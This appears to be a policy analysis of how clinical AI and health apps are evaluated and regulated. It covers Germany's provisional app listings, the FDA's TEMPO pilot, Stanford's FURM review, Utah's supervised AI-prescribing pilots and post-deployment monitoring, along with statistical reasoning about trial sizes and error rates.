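Since 2020, doctors in Germany have been able to prescribe certain health apps that public health insurance pays for. A company first needs the usual European certification. It then applies to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices, which decides within three months. If the company cannot yet prove a benefit, the institute can list the app provisionally for up to a year, and can extend this to two. For a provisional listing, the company must submit early data that make a benefit plausible and a plan for a study comparing patients who use the app with patients who do not. Insurers pay for the app in the meantime. If the study fails to show a benefit, the app loses its listing.

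Most apps have entered the directory provisionally, and some have left it without proving a benefit. The scheme has nonetheless produced many randomised trials, because companies lose their income if they miss the deadline. The scheme would not cover a hospital's sepsis alert, because patients have to use the apps themselves. The apps also carry fairly low risk. Germany opened the directory to class IIb products in 2024 but requires them to prove their benefit before they are listed.

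In December 2025, the FDA announced a looser arrangement, the TEMPO pilot, for digital devices for chronic conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, back pain and depression. Selected companies can supply their products to clinics in ACCESS, a payment programme of the US public insurer Medicare, before the FDA has authorised the products for that use. In return, the companies collect performance data and share it with the agency. The FDA planned to choose up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas.

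ACCESS pays clinics for results such as lower blood pressure, which gives them a reason to drop products that don't work. But results without a control group can mislead. Patients often join a programme when their blood pressure is unusually high, and the next reading tends to be lower even without treatment, so a company could meet its target with a useless app. Germany's comparative studies avoid this error, and TEMPO could too if clinics offered each product first to randomly chosen patients.

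### The three-stage proposal

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose evidence requirements for all AI devices, modelled on the phases of drug development.

| Stage | Evidence | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|
| Before clearance | Retrospective validation on varied patients, with results for demographic groups | None given |
| Around clearance | Prospective study in normal clinical work, measuring safety and usability | 500 patients |
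| After clearance | Trial of patient outcomes at several centres, with results for subgroups | 2,000 patients |

The order is sensible because the cheapest tests come first. Patients would not have to wait for the outcome trial, so the proposal is less strict than the rules for new drugs.

The minimum sizes are harder to defend. The researchers chose 500 patients partly because 73.5% of the registered trials they found were smaller. The requirement would therefore raise standards, but this doesn't show that 500 is enough. If a study of 500 patients recorded no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as six per 1,000.

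A trial of 2,000 patients would probably miss a fall in sepsis deaths as large as the one the San Diego team estimated. For a subgroup that made up a tenth of the patients, the trial could reliably detect only a fall from 20% to about 7%. A fixed minimum sample size would therefore let some companies run trials with little chance of finding a benefit or a harm. Regulators would do better to require companies to calculate the sample size from the outcome and the smallest effect that would matter.

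The proposal also lacks a deadline for the final trial. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse without confirmatory data, and one of them, Tinglong Dai, made the same case in Optometry Times (2025). An expiry date would give companies the same incentive German app makers already have. It should come with a rule about versions. Otherwise, a company could replace its model during the trial and argue that the result no longer applied. Abulibdeh and colleagues do call for strict version records and new validation after certain changes.

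Stricter clearance could also push companies towards products that don't need it. If only regulated devices required a trial of 2,000 patients, a company would have a strong reason to redesign an alert as non-urgent advice with a longer explanation.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of being wrong

The best argument for early access is that delay can lead to avoidable deaths. In the CONCERN trial, units with the warning system had four fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions. If that effect is real, a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would have 80 avoidable deaths for every year it waited. A three-year trial followed by a regulator's review could mean more than 240 avoidable deaths at that hospital alone, or more than 24 if the true effect were a tenth as large.

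The best argument for waiting is that nobody knows in advance which models resemble CONCERN, and a harmful one can go unnoticed. Suppose a model causes one extra death per 1,000 admissions by falsely reassuring staff. At CONCERN's control rate of 0.95%, the same hospital would expect 190 deaths a year without the model and 210 with it. Chance alone can move the yearly total by about 27 in either direction, so the hospital would probably not notice the increase. Useless models also take up staff time. At the alert rate in the Boston study, a sepsis model would send this hospital's staff 2,800 alerts a year, about 2,400 of them false.

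Early access can also make the evidence harder to collect later, because hospitals become reluctant to withhold an alert that clinicians rely on. This is a reason for regulators to attach conditions when they admit a model to the market, which is when they have the most influence.

The most useful condition would be randomisation. If hospitals showed a provisionally admitted alert to a random half of their wards, patients overall would receive half of any benefit or harm during the trial. By the standard formula, confirming an effect as large as CONCERN's would take about 14,600 admissions in total, before allowing for clustering. The hospital in the example would have that many in nine months. Detecting a harm or benefit of one death per 1,000 would take about 280,000 admissions. A regulator could reach that number in a year by admitting the model to 14 hospitals of that size, on condition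 that they all randomised.

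## Hospital review and supervised release

Regulators seldom ask whether a model helps patients, so the hospitals that use it usually have to answer that question. Some hospitals assess each proposed model before they spend money on it. Some products also start under close supervision, which physicians relax in stages if nothing goes wrong. Both practices can stop a poor model early, but neither measures benefit unless it includes a comparison group.

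### Stanford's FURM assessment

Stanford Health Care reviews proposed AI tools through a process called FURM, short for fair, useful and reliable AI models. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, describe how it works:

1. Someone proposes a use. This is usually a clinician who sees a need, a researcher who has built a model or a company that sells one. Stanford's data scientists also look for problems themselves by interviewing and shadowing staff. The model need not exist yet.
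2. In the first stage, assessors estimate whether the idea is worth pursuing. They simulate how much good the model could do with the staff available, project its costs and income, and interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives about ethical problems.
3. In the second stage, they work out how to test and install the model, and name the people responsible for its budget, its software and its use in the clinic.
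4. In the third stage, they plan a silent trial and then a live launch, which Stanford can randomise. They also decide how often to check the model and when to update or retire it.

The data science team can recommend against a proposal, but must then say what changes might alter its advice. A committee of hospital and medical school leaders meets monthly and recommends which proposals should receive money, staff and computing. *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a governance group including executives makes the final decision on launch.

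By early 2024, Stanford had completed the first stage for six proposals and moved two of them towards launch.

| Proposed use | Patients a year | Could it pay for itself? | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve inpatient notes and billing codes | 35,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Find peripheral artery disease | 1,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Measure calcium in the heart's arteries on CT scans | 5,800 | Yes | No |
| Identify sepsis that begins in hospital | 2,700 | No | No |
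| Prevent emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | No | No |
| Find heart attacks in the emergency department | 150 | No | No |

Callahan and colleagues say that a project does not have to pay for itself, but none of the three that needed outside money advanced. The heart attack model would have helped too few patients for its cost, and the cancer model required full-time nurses to contact a fairly small group. The sepsis model's missed cases cost too much relative to the savings from the cases it caught. Callahan and colleagues do not explain why the calcium model stalled, but the question of who would act on its results had come up during its assessment.

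These are sensible reasons not to buy a model, but they are mostly about money and scale. One of the two successful proposals was a documentation tool whose ethical assessment found that it could raise patients' bills. A FURM approval therefore means that a project looks affordable and potentially useful, not that anyone has shown it benefits patients.

*An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* makes the related criticism that FURM reaches its decision through a well-informed process but sets no specific performance standard that a model must meet. Another weakness is that Stanford's data science team builds and installs models as well as assessing them. The committee provides some protection but relies on the team's reports.

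The process is also slow. The team can complete one stage of one assessment a month and hopes to launch three to five projects a year. If one proposal in three passes the first stage, as in the table, each launch requires three first-stage assessments, one second-stage and one third-stage, which take five months in total. The team would then launch only two or three projects a year, while the FDA authorises hundreds of AI devices a year.

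Stanford saves some time by not assessing every tool fully. Stanford Health Care's *Enhancing Patient Care With AI* tells patients that FURM covers every new AI tool, but Becker's Hospital Review quotes Stanford's Dr Shah as saying that software for transcribing Zoom meetings would not need it. When Stanford considered using GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the team carried out only the ethical part of the assessment before a pilot. That made sense for deciding whether to run a pilot, but the pilot then has to test whether the drafts are useful.

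### Lists of permitted tools

Many hospitals have a formulary, a list of the drugs their doctors may normally prescribe. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who counted the trials behind FDA-authorised devices, suggest that hospitals keep similar lists of AI tools. epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026) calls this the realistic near-term option, because hospitals can vet tools against local standards and track them without waiting for new regulations.

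A list of the tools staff may currently use complements an assessment like FURM, which covers one proposal at a time. The list also gives the hospital an occasion to remove a tool. Stanford already keeps a record of every AI system it has launched, which helps it answer enquiries such as one from California's attorney general in 2023.

Each entry should name the model version, the alert threshold, the patients it covers and the staff who receive the output. An entry that said only "Epic sepsis model" would permit both the first version and the more accurate second one. If entries expired after a year, a hospital would at least have to decide whether to keep an old version.

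A hospital's list of approved AI tools can't make up for missing evidence, though. Few authorised devices have a registered prospective trial, so a hospital that required one could approve very few tools. It could instead approve a tool for limited use and record what evidence it must collect before the approval expires.

### Shared assurance laboratories

Few hospitals have a data science team like Stanford's. In January 2024, Nigam Shah of Stanford, John Halamka, Suchi Saria and colleagues proposed in *JAMA* a nationwide network of assurance laboratories to test health AI. A laboratory could evaluate a model once and share the results, so hundreds of hospitals would not have to repeat the work.

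Sharing evaluations would make testing cheaper, but each hospital would still have to pay to integrate the model into its work. If 100 hospitals shared a $100,000 evaluation, each would pay $1,000. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 for integrating a single model into a hospital's work.

Laboratories also need funding, and if developers pay, a strict laboratory may lose customers to a lenient one. The universities and large hospitals best equipped to run laboratories also develop models, so they might judge their own products or a competitor's. Callahan and colleagues, who include Shah, hoped to offer Stanford's services as part of the network. Publishing every result, including failures, and barring laboratories from testing their own institution's models would reduce these conflicts.

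Small hospitals have the most to gain from a laboratory's results because they see too few sepsis cases to test a model quickly. They also have the most reason for caution, because the model might perform differently at a small rural hospital if the laboratory's data came from large teaching hospitals. A small hospital would therefore still need a local test before launch.

By 2026, models still did not have to be tested by the laboratories, and FDA clearance does not depend on a laboratory's report. Callahan and colleagues link the proposal to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In September 2025, the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group that had promoted the laboratories, issued guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. The voluntary guidance asked hospitals to govern and monitor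 AI themselves. In August 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues were still directing hospitals to their own lists.

### Utah's AI prescriptions for acne

A hospital or regulator that approves a product can limit its use at first. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. The software can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne.

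Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians review the prescriptions in three stages. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, gives the company's account of them:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
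| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a sample, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician | None given |

Reports differ on the timing of the later reviews. Lund describes reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a review of a 10% sample each month in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

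Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla exempts the company from certain state rules for 12 months. The agreement states that the exemption is not an endorsement, and it forbids Nolla to limit its liability for harm in its terms of service. That liability gives Nolla a financial reason to prevent errors that the physicians' reviews might miss.

Utah may soon write such arrangements into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill, published on 24 November, that defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating each patient's output before it reaches the patient. By that definition, only the first stage of the acne pilot includes meaningful review.

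A state cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA authorised it. The exemption for decision-support software covers software that advises a health professional. It seems unlikely to apply here, because from the second stage onwards no professional sees the advice before the patient receives the prescription.

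### What a run without errors can prove

If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate may still be above zero, because a rare error can easily fail to appear in a small group. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible. Statisticians approximate it as 3 ÷ n, the rule of three, which gives about 3% for 100 patients.

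Two other Utah pilots, which renew existing prescriptions, include more patients in each stage. In Doctronic's pilot, physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* gives the same numbers for Legion's pilot, which renews psychiatric prescriptions.

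| Patients without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Acne, stage 1 |
| 250 | 1.2% | Renewals, first stage |
| 500 | 0.6% | Acne, up to the 500th patient |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Renewals, second stage |

Software that made a serious error in one in 500 patients would have a 37% chance of treating 500 patients without making one. If it then treated 100,000 people, it would make about 200 serious errors. That error rate may be acceptable when the treatment is a skin cream, whose worst effects are usually mild and reversible, but not when it is a drug that can cause a fatal reaction. The number of patients in each stage should therefore depend on how much harm an error could do.

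The rule also depends on reviewers recognising every serious error, and automation bias could lead them to miss some. Having two physicians review each case independently helps, but it would be safer if one of them chose a treatment before seeing the software's choice.

In the first stage, the software could propose five dangerous prescriptions in 100 patients and still meet both of the company's targets. Physicians can block such prescriptions before they cause harm, and the blocked prescriptions would count as disagreements but not as adverse events. The state could still refuse to let the software continue. A better rule would allow no serious errors in the software's proposals, even if no one was harmed.

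The agreement target is also less strict than it sounds. Software that physicians would agree with 95% of the time in the long run has about a 62% chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100 cases, compared with about 6% for software they would agree with 90% of the time. The stage can therefore screen out clearly poor software, but it may hold back software that just meets the standard. Legion must exceed 98% agreement in its first stage and 99% in its second.

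In the third stage, reviewing a sample provides little protection against rare errors. If the software treated 1,000 patients a month and made serious errors with five of them, a 10% sample would have only about a 41% chance of including any of those errors. Reviewing every reported side effect should catch more errors, but only those whose effects patients notice and report.

Some harm may also appear only after the stages end. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot. They warned that patients who renew prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. A reviewer who checks each renewal on the day it is made might find nothing wrong.

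### Why supervision does not show benefit

Even if physicians agreed with every prescription, the pilot would not show that patients' skin improved because of the software. Some acne clears without treatment, and some patients would otherwise have bought a cream from a pharmacy or seen a doctor. Nolla's main argument for the software is that it reaches people who would otherwise go without care. To test this, researchers need to know what happens to similar people who do not get the software.

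The company could find out by offering the app immediately to a random half of applicants and three months later to the rest. Physicians could use the face scans to rate how each group's skin had changed, without knowing who had used the app. If acne cleared in 30% of people who waited and 40% of those who started at once, the trial would need about 350 people per group by the standard sample-size formula. That is not many more than are due to be closely supervised in the pilot anyway.

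This trial would be small because the outcome is common and the hoped-for effect is large. A sepsis model is harder to test in a trial because measuring its effect on deaths takes thousands of patients. Physicians also cannot approve each alert as easily as a prescription, because nobody knows at the time whether the patient will develop sepsis.

Utah does not require applicants to run a randomised comparison, but it may be moving in that direction. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce asks applicants to provide benchmarks for moving to the next phase and a plan for returning to an earlier one if results get worse. The state has also used slides to ask outside experts to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, and it lists structured, monitored trials among the possible approaches. TechRepublic cites an analysis of the Doctronic pilot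 that called for independent evaluation and public reporting of results. Without these, other states would have to rely largely on companies' own accounts.

### When a warning should lead to a trial

Fosset and colleagues propose a protocol for deciding what to do if a model's results get worse once it is in full use. They distinguish between monitoring the model's accuracy, monitoring patient outcomes, and running a study that can show whether the model caused those outcomes. A model can stay accurate but stop helping because staff no longer act on its alerts. It can also lose accuracy without doing harm if clinicians ignore its mistakes.

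The hospital sets limits in advance, such as the largest acceptable fall in calibration or the lowest acceptable accuracy for older patients. A clinician, a statistician and a regulatory specialist judge each warning together.

| What monitoring finds | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| A change within the limits, with no measurable effect on patients | Keeps watching |
| A change beyond the limits | Pauses the model or returns to an earlier version for the affected patients, and looks for the cause |
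| Doubt about whether staff followed the procedure for updates | Audits the procedure, without a trial |
| A loss of accuracy that may be affecting patients | Corrects the model, then runs a trial that measures both its accuracy and a patient outcome |
| A major failure, or a change in the disease's definition or standard treatment | Pauses the model and runs a full trial of patient outcomes before using it again |

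Fosset and colleagues would let low-risk models with good external validation run under monitoring alone. New or high-risk models would need a trial before launch, so for these models the protocol supplements trial evidence.

Setting the limits is the hardest part, and the right values will differ between hospitals. A team that checked five measures every week, each with a 5% chance of a false warning, would get about 13 false warnings a year. If the team paused the model each time, patients would repeatedly lose a useful alert. It could instead pause the model only when a warning persists for several weeks, but it should act at once on evidence of serious harm.

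Measured accuracy can also fall because the model is preventing sepsis, so the team should rule this out before it retrains or withdraws the model. If there is no sign of serious harm, the hospital could pause alerts on randomly chosen wards instead of everywhere. Comparing those wards with the rest would give some evidence of whether the alerts still helped.

Requiring a full trial every time a disease is redefined seems too strict. In 2016, international guidelines redefined sepsis to focus on organ damage. A model trained on the old definition would look less accurate under the new one, even if nurses received the same alerts and treated the same patients. If treatment has not changed, the hospital may only need to recount its cases and reconsider its alert threshold. A major change in treatment is a better reason for a new trial, because it can alter how much an early alert helps.

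Many hospitals could not carry out the protocol alone. Fosset and colleagues recommend an oversight team with at least five roles, including a data scientist and a patient or community representative. Running the trials would be even harder. At the Boston rate, a hospital with 20,000 stays a year has about 660 sepsis patients. It would need more than 12 years to confirm a fall in deaths as large as the San Diego estimate. Thirteen hospitals of that size could enrol enough patients in about a year, before allowing for clustering. The model's vendor or a large hospital group is therefore better placed to organise such a trial than the hospital that first notices the problem.
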